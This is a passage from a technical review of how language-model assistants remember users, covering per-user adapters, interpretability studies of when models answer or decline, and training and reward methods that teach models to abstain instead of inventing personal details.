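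The category scores support the same conclusion. The plain adapter scored above 10% in only two categories, boundary questions and conflicts. A model can do well on both by learning standard replies such as "you haven't told me that" and "no, that isn't right", without remembering much about the user. Its 88.8% therefore mostly measures how often it declines. When Fang and colleagues left the refusals out of the training material, adapters trained this way almost stopped abstaining.

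The harmonic mean of the score on answerable questions and the boundary score is 34% for the plain adapter, 50% for retrieval, 56% for the extracted facts and 64% for the distilled adapter. By this measure, an adapter can handle both kinds of question better than text retrieval does. Deng's 8.7% therefore reflects how those particular adapters were trained rather than a fixed limit on memory in weights.

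### Does the distilled adapter ever abstain?

The appendix to Fang and colleagues' paper seems to contradict their table. In the appendix, they write that the distilled adapter never abstains on boundary questions and invents answers instead, citing as evidence that none of its replies to those questions counted as omitted. But in the table, the adapter is scored as correct on 81.7% of boundary questions, where the right response is to decline.

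Under the scoring rules, declining a boundary question is correct because the history contains no answer, so there is nothing for the model to omit. The omission rate would be zero whether a system declined every boundary question or invented an answer to each one, so a rate of zero is not evidence of either. The 81.7% means that the adapter declined about 277 of the 339 questions, and the judge counted the other 62 or so as hallucinations.

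About a fifth of those verdicts were on abstentions that, as Fang and colleagues found, the judge had wrongly marked as incorrect. A model that never abstains could not have produced these responses. Correcting the verdicts would raise the adapter's score to about 85%. The judge had accepted nearly identical refusals from a text system, so the adapter probably trails retrieval on boundary questions by closer to 4 points than the 7 in the table.

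### What happens when an adapter forgets

Fang and colleagues found that as the distilled adapter forgot what it had learned, its hallucinations increased more than its omissions. They repeated the questions after 100 further sessions of conversation, during which training continued to update the adapter. Overall accuracy fell from 59.9% to 32.6%, while hallucinated answers rose from 33.0% to 51.7% and omissions from 7.1% to 15.7%. Accuracy on boundary questions, which ask about details the adapter never learned, rose slightly to 88.1%.

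The model still declined questions about details the user had never given, but it usually gave a wrong answer when it had forgotten a detail the user had given. If it declined questions by checking what it knew, it should have declined many more after forgetting. It seems instead to have learned which kinds of question to decline. This is possible because unanswerable benchmark questions often ask for oddly precise details, such as an exact salary. In Deng's data too, a small classifier could usually tell absence probes from presence probes by their wording alone.

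Style would not separate Ines's answerable questions from her unanswerable ones as clearly. "What is my favourite book?" has the same wording whether or not she has named one, and whether the adapter still holds the title or has lost it. An adapter that recognises unanswerable questions by their style would treat all these cases alike.

Retrieval declined much less, from 47.8% to 36.5% after 100 sessions, and was already ahead of the adapter after 20. The later tests contain fewer questions (178 at 100 sessions, down from 1,438), so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the adapter's decline is much too steep to be due to chance. Fang and colleagues conclude that adapters suit recent material and text suits older material, and they combine the two by checking the adapter's answers against a text store.

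The adapter's lead may also depend on using a small model. Fang and colleagues repeated the comparison at three sizes, reporting overall accuracy only.

| Model size | Retrieved text | Extracted facts in prompt | Plain adapter | Distilled adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 45.6% | 48.0% | 15.9% | 57.4% |
| 9 billion | 47.8% | 51.9% | 36.9% | 59.9% |
| 27 billion | 47.4% | 61.4% | 58.3% | 62.6% |

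The distilled adapter's advantage over a prompt containing extracted facts shrank from 9.4 points to 1.2 as the model grew, and the plain adapter nearly caught up. The models behind commercial assistants are probably much larger than 27 billion parameters. If this trend continues, storing the memory in text or in weights might make little difference to their overall accuracy. The paper doesn't report boundary scores by model size, so it is unknown whether larger models also abstain better with an adapter.

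### Effects on text unrelated to the user

Li measured how an adapter trained on a user's facts affects a model's predictions of ordinary text unrelated to that user. The base model had 1.22 billion parameters, and Li trained a separate adapter for each of 20 synthetic users. Bits per byte on the unrelated text, which is higher when predictions are worse, rose by an average of 1.784, to more than three times its original value.

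For comparison, Li stored the same facts in a model that has a separate memory table. The last few words of a question determine which rows of the table the model reads, and storing a fact means writing only to those rows. This raised the error on unrelated text by 0.00005 bits per byte, less than 1/30,000 of the increase the adapter caused.

These figures come from heavy training (1,500 steps for each fact) on a small model without instruction tuning, and a user of a stronger model might notice nothing. For 85% of users, the adapter made the small model worse at indirect questions, which require reasoning from a stored fact. On four instruction-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, adapters improved the average score on such questions, and scores fell for at most 20% of users. Li argues that the disturbance remains in the stronger models, but that their reasoning ability hides it.

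The memory table avoids the disturbance but would not by itself make a model abstain. If Ines asks what her favourite book is and no row matches her words, the table contributes almost nothing. The model then answers from its ordinary weights, as it would for any other user, with no signal that a fact is missing. This can happen even when the table contains the fact, because the lookup depends on exact wording. A rephrased question can miss the row unless the system has also stored the fact under that phrasing.

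### Where an adapter's invented answers come from

When a text-based assistant answers *Atomic Habits* and none of the retrieved entries mentions a book, the title must have come from the model's weights. When the user's facts are stored in an adapter, they are also in weights, so the same answer is harder to trace. It could be parametric intrusion from the base model's general knowledge, or it could instead come from a garbled version of the user's own facts or a response pattern the adapter learned in training.

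Some of the published errors look like intrusions. Fang and colleagues describe an adapter that stated specific salaries and body weights for users who had never mentioned them, and gave different figures when asked the same question in later sessions. A stored fact, even a wrong one, would more likely have produced the same figure each time. One would expect varying but believable figures from a model that has learned the usual range of salaries and generates a number within it.

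Other errors don't fit that description. In another of the paper's examples, a model asked for a user's middle name gave part of the surname, so it used the user's own information in the wrong place. On Deng's question about a peanut allergy, a guess from the population prior would probably be "no" and would pass. An adapter that says "yes" has more likely learned to confirm whatever it is asked, because its training included no questions where the right reply was that the subject had never come up. Deng calls all such answers confabulation, whatever their cause.

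With text memory, a researcher can test for intrusion by asking the same question with an empty store. With an adapter, the researcher can remove it and ask the base model, but this comparison is less clean because Li's measurements show that an adapter can alter the model's behaviour on text unrelated to the user. The base model's most likely guess may therefore differ from the one the adapted model would make from general knowledge. A better control might be to put Ines's question to a model carrying another user's adapter, trained in the same way on a history that also mentions no books. If several such adapters all produced *Atomic Habits*, the title would almost certainly have come from the base model's knowledge. If each produced a different book that suited its own user, the facts stored in the adapters must have contributed.

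## What happens inside the model when it answers or declines

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every word or part of a word. Researchers can read and change these states while the model runs to study how it comes to answer or decline. Most of this work concerns questions about public figures, films and songs, but it suggests how a guess about a user might arise.

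### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had Google's open model Gemma 2 complete sentences about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits an internal state into a few active features, many of which respond to one recognisable kind of content. Some features in the middle layers were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" or the invented film *20 Angry Men*.

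The researchers tested whether the features affect behaviour by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to its internal state. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the smaller Gemma model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It declined far fewer when they removed that feature's direction from the weights. Without any changes, the model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but when they strengthened the known-name feature, it invented an answer.

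Researchers at Anthropic traced the same behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in 2025. According to Itai and colleagues' summary, the model declines by default, features for known entities suppress this refusal, and hallucinations occur when the suppression misfires. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model declined because the unfamiliar name left the default in place. When the researchers strengthened the features for known answers, it named a seemingly random sport.

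They also examined a mistake the model made without steering. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper from his field that he did not write. His familiar name had weakly activated the known-answer features, and when the researchers suppressed those features enough, the model declined to answer. Like *Atomic Habits*, the wrong answer was a well-known title of the right kind.

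### What steering can prove

A feature that is active on unfamiliar names could have no influence on the answer. If changing the feature changes the answer, it has some influence. However, a large enough change can put the model into a state that no real question would produce, so it may not show how the model normally decides. The Anthropic researchers needed changes much larger than the features' usual values, and strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan.

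Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested Ferrando and colleagues' features for this problem. The original steering method raised abstention on 400 questions about unknown names from 33.0% to 79.0%. On a new set of questions, when they set the unknown-name feature to a value near the top of its normal range, abstention rose by 1.5 points, which could be chance. Setting it to the much higher value that steering reaches raised abstention by 12.0 points. They made both changes only at the name, while the original method also steered at the words after it, which may explain its larger effect.

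They then paired questions about known and unknown names and swapped parts of the model's internal state between them. Copying a feature's value from the unknown-name question into the known-name question should make the model decline if that feature is enough to produce abstention. The reverse swap should make the model stop declining if it depends on the feature. They repeated the test with a broader direction, the average difference between the model's states for known and unknown names. Each percentage is a share of the normal difference in abstention between the two kinds of question.

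| What they swapped | Model | Reproduced by copying in | Eliminated by reverse swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference | Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference | Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

The effects of the two single features are too small to distinguish from zero. In Llama, the average difference was nearly enough to make the model decline, but the model usually still declined without it, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. Recognising a name probably influences abstention, but these features do not control it in the way the steering results seemed to show.

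### Some models answer by default

Unlike models that decline by default, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, seems to answer unless a cue in the question, such as a recent date, triggers a refusal. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to it. The model declined 147, all about events after its training data ended, and nearly all questions of that kind mention a year. It declined no questions about earlier facts, though it got 156 of them wrong. Kazei found a feature that produces the opening words of a refusal, but none that marks an invented answer.

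Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Gemma and Claude, declining 97.5% of the recent questions that it did not answer correctly. Kazei suggests that the default depends on how a developer trains a model after pretraining.

Steering Qwen towards refusal had a limited effect. At the higher settings, nearly all of the 30 previously wrong answers began with refusal wording such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 30% ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Garg and colleagues saw similar replies in memory systems.

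### A hypothesis about the favourite book

None of these studies traced a question about the user. If the account from Claude 3.5 Haiku applies to personal questions, an intrusion could arise as follows:

1. Ines asks "What is my favourite book?", and the features for declining are active by default.
2. The question contains no unfamiliar name to reinforce them. "My" is an ordinary word, although the weights hold nothing about the person it refers to.
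3. Favourite books are a familiar subject, so the question activates some of the known-answer features, as Karpathy's name did, and these weaken the default.
4. If the default gives way, the model must produce a title. Features that favour book titles make the most common ones likely, and the model names *Atomic Habits*.

A retrieved entry about reading on her breaks could make the subject seem more familiar and weaken the default further. That could be one reason GPT-4o mostly declined when Mem0's store was nearly empty.

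A model like Qwen3-1.7B would need no such failure. It would name a title because nothing in the question triggers a refusal.

Researchers could test the hypothesis with Che and Li's swaps. They would write two prompts that differ only in whether Ines's record names her favourite book, then copy the internal state at the word "book" from the prompt with the title into the one without it. If the model stopped declining and named a bestseller, the copied state would have carried only a signal that an answer was available. If it named the title from the record, the state would have carried the title itself.

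It is also unclear whether a model would treat Ines's question as one about something it doesn't know or as an incomplete question. Itai and colleagues compared these cases in Qwen3-4B, using pairs of questions that differed only in the phrase that called for abstention. They found one direction for ambiguous questions and another for questions about invented people and works, with a cosine similarity of 0.16 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap). Subtracting the ambiguity direction still made the model abstain less on questions about invented names. The two kinds of abstention therefore rely partly on the same mechanism, but a model that reliably declines questions about invented films may not decline questions about its user.

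### Layers that favour what the model learned in training

World knowledge can also override a record that does contain the answer. In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this error using public facts. They asked Llama 3 8B questions without any supporting text, kept the questions it answered consistently, and sorted the answers by whether they agreed with a reliable passage. They then compared activity in the model's feed-forward networks, the part of each layer that earlier research links to stored facts. In layers 20 to 29, more units were active for answers that contradicted the passage.

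Their remedy multiplies the activity of the eight most affected feed-forward networks by a factor between 0 and 1. They chose 0, which switches these networks off, and then trained the model further to prefer the supplied text. The table gives averages over six sets of questions on which the model's own answer was wrong. The first row is calculated from the separate results.

| Version of the model, with the passage in its prompt | Gave the passage's answer | Gave its answer from training |
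|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Networks switched off | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Further training only | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Both | 69.5% | 6.2% |

Switching off the networks helped on its own, but after further training it reduced the use of old answers by only another 0.8 points. The effect was also less specific than the name ParamMute suggests. Switching off the networks made the wrong answers less probable, which Huang and colleagues take as causal evidence, but it also made the right answers less probable, even with the passage in the prompt. The perplexity of the right answers, which is higher when the model gives them lower probability, rose from 7.35 to 46.89 and fell to 1.62 only after the further training. The same networks evidently help the model use a passage as well as recall facts.

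This remedy is a poor fit for parametric intrusion, where the user's record contains no answer for the model to prefer over its world knowledge. Every training example had a correct answer, so the model was not trained to abstain. An assistant whose world knowledge is suppressed might also fail to recognise that macarons are unsafe for a user with a nut allergy.

### Recall and abstention in a per-user adapter

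A per-user adapter also stores the user's facts in weights, so suppressing stored knowledge to prevent guesses could suppress those facts too. Deng found evidence of such a trade-off in adapters for Qwen3-4B. Training changed the adapters most in the query projections of the model's last 15 layers (21 to 35). A query projection helps determine which earlier words the model draws on as it processes each new one. The more a user's adapter had changed in these layers, the better the model recalled facts in that user's history (a correlation of 0.41) and the less reliably it abstained when a fact was absent (−0.49).

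These correlations could have a common cause, such as some histories being easier to learn than others. Deng therefore set the adapter's weights in these projections to zero and asked the questions again. As controls, Deng did the same to the query projections of earlier layers and to the value projections of the same late layers. Value projections determine what information the model takes from the words it draws on.

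| Adapter weights set to zero | Correct abstention | Recall of present facts |
|---|---|---|
| Query projections, layers 21–35 | +33.0 points (40.3% to 73.3%) | −19.7 points (42.0% to 22.3%) |
| Query projections, layers 5–19 | −3.0 points | +2.0 points |
| Value projections, layers 21–35 | +18.7 points | −12.0 points |

The intervention shows that these weights contribute both to recalling facts and to inventing answers. The late layers matter more than the early ones. The effect extends beyond the query projections, since zeroing the value projections had more than half as large an effect. The starting abstention rate of 40.3% matches neither of the adapter's scores in Deng's main experiment.

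A simpler explanation is that zeroing the weights partly removes the adapter, so the model loses some of the user's facts and some of the tendency to answer that it learned with them. Under this explanation, the late layers matter most because training changed them most, not because they have a special role in abstention.

The gain in abstention did not clearly make the system better, because the harmonic mean of recall and abstention fell from about 41% to 34% while their arithmetic mean rose from 41% to 48%. The experiment also does not prove that improving one in an adapter must reduce the other, since Fang and colleagues' distilled adapter, which was trained on both facts to recall and questions to decline, did fairly well at both.

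### Do personal and factual information overlap?

Sun and colleagues argue that a user's history can distort answers about the world because personal and factual information overlap inside the model. Adding the history to the prompt shifts the model's internal state. If that shift is not at right angles to the direction that carries factual information, it also alters the factual information.

The evidence comes from comparing the final-layer states for answers given with and without the user's history. The states differed more when the history led to a wrong answer than when the answer stayed correct. But the wrong-answer cases were defined as questions the model had answered correctly without the history, so the two answers contained different words. Different words produce different final-layer states whether or not personal and factual information overlap.

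Their steering method, called FPPS, starts by finding the layer where the history most changes the probability of the correct answer. At that layer, a small classifier reads the internal state *h* and estimates the probability *p* that the history is distorting a fact. The hard version of the method subtracts the whole shift caused by the history when *p* exceeds a threshold. The soft version adjusts the state by degrees:

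*h*′ = *h* + *γ*(*p* − 0.5)*s*

Here *γ* sets the strength, and *s* points from the average state for personal questions towards the average state for factual ones. The adjustment reduces the influence of the history when *p* is above 0.5 and increases it when *p* is below 0.5. A third version uses soft steering below the threshold and removes the shift above it.

FPPS restored much of the factual accuracy lost on PFQABench, but this doesn't show that the two kinds of information overlap. Subtracting the whole shift returns that layer to the state it would have without the history, which should help whenever the history is misleading, whatever the reason.

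FPPS would not prevent Ines's assistant from naming *Atomic Habits* either. Its classifier learned to distinguish factual questions that the model got wrong because of the user's history from personal questions that the history helped it answer. The classifier would probably treat Ines's question as personal and increase the influence of her history, which mentions no book.

### From small models to large assistants

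Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, all the models in these experiments are open and have between 1 and 14 billion parameters. The results differ even among the open models. Steering had weaker effects on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma than on the 2-billion-parameter one, and the same swap gave opposite patterns in Gemma and Llama. Huang and colleagues and Deng report layer numbers for particular models, and there is no reason to expect the same layers to matter in a commercial assistant.

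Model size may not be the main obstacle to generalising. Kazei measured how much a model's internal state improves predictions of whether its answer will be correct, compared with using the question alone. On one set of questions, the improvement was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 5.8 for Qwen3-4B and 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. The gap between model families was much larger than the gap between the two Qwen3 sizes, which suggests that the way developers train their models matters more than size. Llama's developers trained it to decline questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such training.

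Many current assistants also reason at length before they answer. Itai and colleagues found that steering Qwen3-4B had almost the same pattern of effects with reasoning on as with it off, but they did not test a large reasoning model. The internal account is therefore most useful as a source of hypotheses about commercial assistants. Testing those hypotheses requires the model's weights, which only the developer has for most of these assistants.

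## Training models to abstain on personal questions

A developer who has a model's weights can also train it to abstain. The oldest method is to fine-tune the model with "I don't know" as a target answer. R-Tuning, from 2023, first asks the model the questions in a training set and sorts them by whether it answers correctly. It then trains the model to express confidence on the questions it got right and doubt on the rest.

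R-Tuning accounts only for the knowledge in a model's parameters, but an assistant with a memory also has text in its prompt. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge*, sorted questions by both sources. Their framework, now called UniKnow, has four cases, each with its own training target.

| | Text contains an answer | Text does not contain one |
|---|---|---|
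| Model knows the answer | Follow the text, even if it contradicts the model | Answer from the weights |
| Model does not know it | Follow the text | Abstain |

The researchers counted a question as known if the model, given no text, answered it correctly in at least seven of ten attempts, and as unknown if it got none right. They left out the questions in between. They then trained small open models on 1,000 questions about public facts, pairing each question with four texts: one with the usual answer, one with an altered answer, one random text, and one found by a search but lacking the answer.

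On trivia questions, Llama 3 8B trained on the four cases got 67.9% right and 15.3% wrong, and declined the rest. When trained to answer every time, it got 75.5% right and 24.5% wrong. An untrained version instructed to decline when necessary got 53.1% right and 23.6% wrong. The four-case training also made the model decline some questions it could have answered from its weights, mainly questions from unfamiliar fields.

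Kim and colleagues' method trains a model to answer known questions from its weights when it has no useful text, which is right for public facts but wrong for personal ones. If Ines asks whether she owns a phone, a guess of "yes" is right for about 97 users in 100, so their test would usually count the question as known. The model would then learn to answer it from its weights, which is parametric intrusion. To use this method in a personal memory system, a developer would have to treat every fact about a user as unknown, however easy it is to guess.

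### Refusal examples in a per-user adapter

Fang and colleagues did train on personal questions. After each session with a user, a language model extracts the key facts, writing each as one dated sentence, and turns each fact into three kinds of question and answer. If Ines has said that she works nights as a nurse, the examples could be as follows:

- A paraphrase asks for the fact in different words ("What does Ines do for a living?"), so that the adapter learns the fact and not one particular phrasing.
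- A counterfactual states the fact wrongly ("Ines works in an office, doesn't she?"), and the target answer corrects it.
- An "unknown" question asks for something the session did not record ("Which hospital does Ines work at?"), and the target answer is a refusal.

The questions use the same prompt format as the later test, and only the answer counts towards the training loss. Training on the extracted sentences or the raw conversation worked poorly.

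For their distilled adapter, Fang and colleagues minimise the following loss:

*L* = E[ Σᵢ KL( *T*(· | *q*, *M*, *y*₁…*y*ᵢ₋₁) ‖ *S*(· | *q*, *y*₁…*y*ᵢ₋₁) ) ]

Here *S* is the model with the adapter, *y* is its answer to a question *q*, and *T* is the base model with the user's recent memories *M* in its prompt. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities for each word *i* differ. The loss adds up these differences over the answer and averages the totals over many questions.

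If the adapter starts to name a hospital, the base model should give a refusal a higher probability, because *M*, which is in its prompt, mentions no hospital. Training then moves the adapter towards refusing. The quality of this training signal depends on how well the base model uses the memories, and with all the extracted facts in its prompt, it handled only 70.5% of boundary questions correctly. During training it had a shorter list of at most 12,000 characters, which may explain why the adapter scored higher than 70.5%.

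Fang and colleagues left the "unknown" questions out of the training examples to measure the effect of the refusals. They tested the adapters on 4,428 questions, including repeats from later sessions. The column for all answerable questions is calculated from the published figures.

| Training examples | Boundary questions | All answerable questions | Basic recall | Facts that changed | Hallucinated answers |
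|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With refusals | 88.4% | 24% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 29.9% |
| Without refusals, 100 training steps | 0.8% | 31% | 24.6% | 21.4% | About 60% |
| Without refusals, 200 training steps | 3.4% | 33% | 28.8% | 22.7% | About 60% |

When trained without refusal examples, the adapter almost never declined a boundary question. Fang and colleagues conclude that it abstains only because of those examples, and the figures support this. They do not discuss the improvement in recall when the examples were removed. The share of missing or incomplete answers also fell, from 30.6% to about 16%. The refusal examples had evidently taught the adapter to decline many questions it could have answered.

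In a smaller test, doubling the number of refusals and corrections raised the boundary score by about 5 points, but accuracy fell from 27% to 18% on questions that apply a fact to a new situation and from 33% to 22% on those that need several steps. Overall accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points. The test is weak evidence because it had only 196 questions and changed two kinds of example at once, but its result matches the larger experiment's finding that more refusals mean less recall.

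The scores in the row with refusals match the plain fine-tuned adapter's scores elsewhere in the paper, so the experiment probably did not test the distilled adapter. The distilled adapter balanced recall and abstention better, but how much it depends on the refusal examples is unknown.

Fang and colleagues also measured the probability that the distilled adapter gave to one fixed refusal after each question. In comparisons between an unanswerable question and an answerable one, this probability was higher for the unanswerable question about 92% of the time. But it was no better than chance at predicting which of the adapter's answers were wrong. This suggests that the adapter had learned to distinguish questions that no user history would answer, but not to detect whether it still held a particular fact. The refusal probability is therefore not a check on an answer's source or a useful measure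 of confidence.

### An adapter that reads whether a memory exists

In *Some Memories Must Fade*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) trained a model to detect whether its weights hold a usable memory. They stored a simulated user's facts in 32 columns of the weights of an adapter for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Each fact went into a pair of columns, which gave 496 possible slots.

The columns fade at different rates. After Δ*t* days, the system multiplies a column's weights by exp(−Δ*t*/*τ*), where *τ* is the column's lifespan setting. With a *τ* of 25 days, a memory keeps about 14% of its strength after 50 days. A small controller network determines whether the system stores each new fact, how many training steps it uses and which *τ* it applies. The controller should give Ines's job a long lifespan and today's lunch a short one.

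A second adapter, the retrieval adapter, turns the contents of a slot into a reply. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh trained it before deployment by writing random facts at random strengths and then asking for them. If the slot was empty, the target was "Unknown". If the fact had been written with only 20 training steps, the target was "Unknown" 90% of the time and the fact otherwise. At 150 steps, the target was always the fact. A model tends to invent a value when a memory is faint, and these targets teach it to abstain instead. If the probability of "Unknown" falls too quickly as memories get stronger, the model still invents answers, and if it falls too slowly, the model declines almost everything.

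The system was tested on 15 simulated users with 4,584 questions. Some questions asked for a fact while it was still valid, and others asked after it had expired, when the correct reply was "Unknown". The table compares the system with PCGrad, a method from continual learning, which aims to add new knowledge without losing old knowledge.

| System | Recall of valid facts | Abstention on expired facts |
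|---|---|---|
| PCGrad, the strongest of the continual-learning methods tested | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Retrieval adapter with managed memory | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The gain in abstention is much larger than the loss of recall, but it is not due to the retrieval adapter alone, because the adapter can detect that a memory is faint only if something has made it fade. When the system used 20 steps to write every fact and had no controller, abstention was between 0.01 and 0.22, depending on the kind of fact. At 80 steps, it was at most 0.01.

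The system also recalled only 33% of lasting facts, such as a user's profession, while they were still valid. This is mainly because facts share columns, and each new fact replaces the lifespan setting of the columns it uses. A remark about Ines's lunch could therefore make the system forget her job within weeks. Reserving separate columns for lasting facts raised their recall to 70%, but the rate of correct abstention once those facts expired fell from 81% to 67%, and each user's adapter needed twice as much storage.

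These personal questions provide little direct evidence about intrusion. Every question concerned something the user had once mentioned, so none was like asking for a favourite book that Ines never named. The main test also replaced real words with placeholders such as "FRUIT_4", so the model had no popular answer to guess from world knowledge. When the researchers repeated the test in ordinary language, overall accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on the shortest-lived facts fell from 0.59 to 0.47. World knowledge may have contributed to that fall, but so may differences in how facts are stored when they come from ordinary sentences.

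Of the methods tested, this one still comes closest to checking the source, because the reply depends on what is in the slot and not on how likely an answer sounds. The shared columns are again its weak point when a question is about something never mentioned. The slot for Ines's favourite book could contain traces of two unrelated facts, so the retrieval adapter might not recognise it as empty.

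### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each of the model's answers, not a target answer for every example as fine-tuning does. The model attempts each question several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the average for that question more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and gives one right answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, so the average is 0.125. The abstentions and the wrong answers fall equally far below the average, so training discourages them equally and encourages only the lucky guess. Right-or-wrong scoring builds into training the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues described in benchmarks.

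Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, add a reward for abstaining that depends on how hard the question is for the model. They first measure *p*, the share of attempts the model gets right before it learns to abstain. The basic reward for abstaining is then

*R* = 1 − max(*p*, 0.05)^*γ*,

where *γ*, which they call the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1. Lower values reward abstention less. They got the best balance at *γ* = 0.2.

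If the model in the example also got one attempt in eight right beforehand, *p* is 0.125 and *R* is 0.34. The eight attempts now earn 1.68 points, an average of 0.21. Abstentions earn more than the average and wrong answers earn less, so training encourages the model to abstain. The right answer still earns the most, so training also encourages the model to keep trying to find it.

The method also adjusts the reward if the model abstains too often or too rarely across a batch of questions. Suppose the formula predicts that the model should abstain on 30% of a batch. If it abstains on 51%, the reward for abstaining on the example question drops from 0.34 to −0.06, which is lower than the reward for a wrong answer. If it abstains on 15%, the reward rises to 0.67.

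Before these adjustments, a model trained with *γ* = 0.2 gets a higher expected reward by abstaining when its chance *p* of being right is below about 25%. The model earns the point only when its answer is right, so the expected reward for answering is *p*, which should be compared with 1 − *p*^*γ*. Zhang and colleagues instead compare *p*^*γ* with 1 − *p*^*γ*, which would put the threshold near 3%.

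The models in the table are versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained to answer questions that require several searches of Wikipedia. The figures are averages over three benchmarks, and the share of wrong answers is calculated from the other two columns. The model in the first row was fine-tuned on refusals, which is the older method, and the others had further reinforcement learning.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
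|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with 20% refusal examples | 51.2% | 35.7% | 13.1% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 for abstaining | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Adjusted reward, *γ* = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| Adjusted reward, *γ* = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

At *γ* = 0.2, abstention rose by 18 points compared with the right-or-wrong reward, while right answers fell by only 2.3 points. Most of the new abstentions therefore replaced wrong answers. The fixed reward prevented about as many errors but reduced right answers by 6.4 points, because it gave the same credit for declining an easy question as for declining a hard one.

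A fixed reward for abstaining can also make training fail completely. The models in the table were first trained on 5,000 worked examples of searching. When Zhang and colleagues skipped that step, a reward of just 0.05 produced a model that declined 99.9% of questions.

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why a model that almost always abstains does not recover. Ordinary training maximises the expected reward, which is the chance of success plus *c* times the chance of abstaining, where *c* is the reward for abstaining. If a model abstains 99% of the time and succeeds 1% of the time, and *c* is 0.4, the expected reward is 0.406. Doubling the success rate raises this only to 0.412. The push towards answering shrinks as the model approaches constant abstention, so the model keeps abstaining.

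Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − *c*) log(chance of success) + *c* log(1 − chance of error).

In the same example, doubling the success rate raises this quantity by 0.6 × log 2, or about 0.42, which is about 70 times the gain under the ordinary objective. The objective therefore still strongly rewards improvement when a model rarely succeeds. Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics, using a sentence in the prompt to select one of five levels of caution. On problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by only 3.1 percentage points.

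Neither study used personal questions. Both methods also teach a model to judge how likely it is to succeed, not where its answer comes from. In Arora and colleagues' examples, the model writes that it isn't confident of solving the problem and then declines. This training should help with the question about Ines's favourite book, where any guess is probably wrong, but it would discourage abstention on the question about her phone. With *p* = 0.97 and *γ* = 0.2, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives abstention a reward of 0.006, while "yes" has an expected reward of 0.97. The model would therefore learn to commit intrusions when the resulting answers are usually correct.

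### Reasoning training and newer models

Developers now train many models to reason at length, mostly on mathematics and code, with rewards that depend on whether the answer is right. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how this training affects abstention, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One example resembles a personal question with a gap in the user's record: a dog owner gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, but doesn't state the dog's weight.

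Reasoning training reduced correct abstention by 24% on average in two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, compared with the models they were built from, including on mathematics and science questions. Giving s1.1 more time to reason made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

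A second comparison followed one model, Tülu 3, through its stages of training. Fine-tuning on example answers and then on human preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question, but the final stage, which used right-or-wrong rewards, reduced it. The exception was questions with missing context, where abstention dropped sharply in the first stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the example answers included too few cases with missing information. When a memory system has no record of a fact about the user, a question about that fact is also missing context, so this exception matters more for memory systems than the average result.

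The models in that study are now old, but newer open models have the same weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, on samples from AbstentionBench and on school mathematics problems with one number removed. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, even with a warning in the prompt that information might be missing. Most of their counterparts without reasoning training were better at abstaining.

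The reasoning models often noticed that information was missing but carried on. They needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore rewarded correct outcomes and penalised reasoning that continued after the model had established whether anything was missing. This improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%, while the models remained about as good at answering. The training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. The reward teaches something closer to checking whether the prompt contains the information needed than to general caution.

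Arora and colleagues' model, trained only on mathematics, also improved on AbstentionBench. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its abstentions that are justified, was 0.677 at the most cautious setting, compared with 0.590 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a standard model of the same size. At a less cautious setting, the trained model scored only 0.472, so much of the improvement depends on the level of caution set in the prompt.

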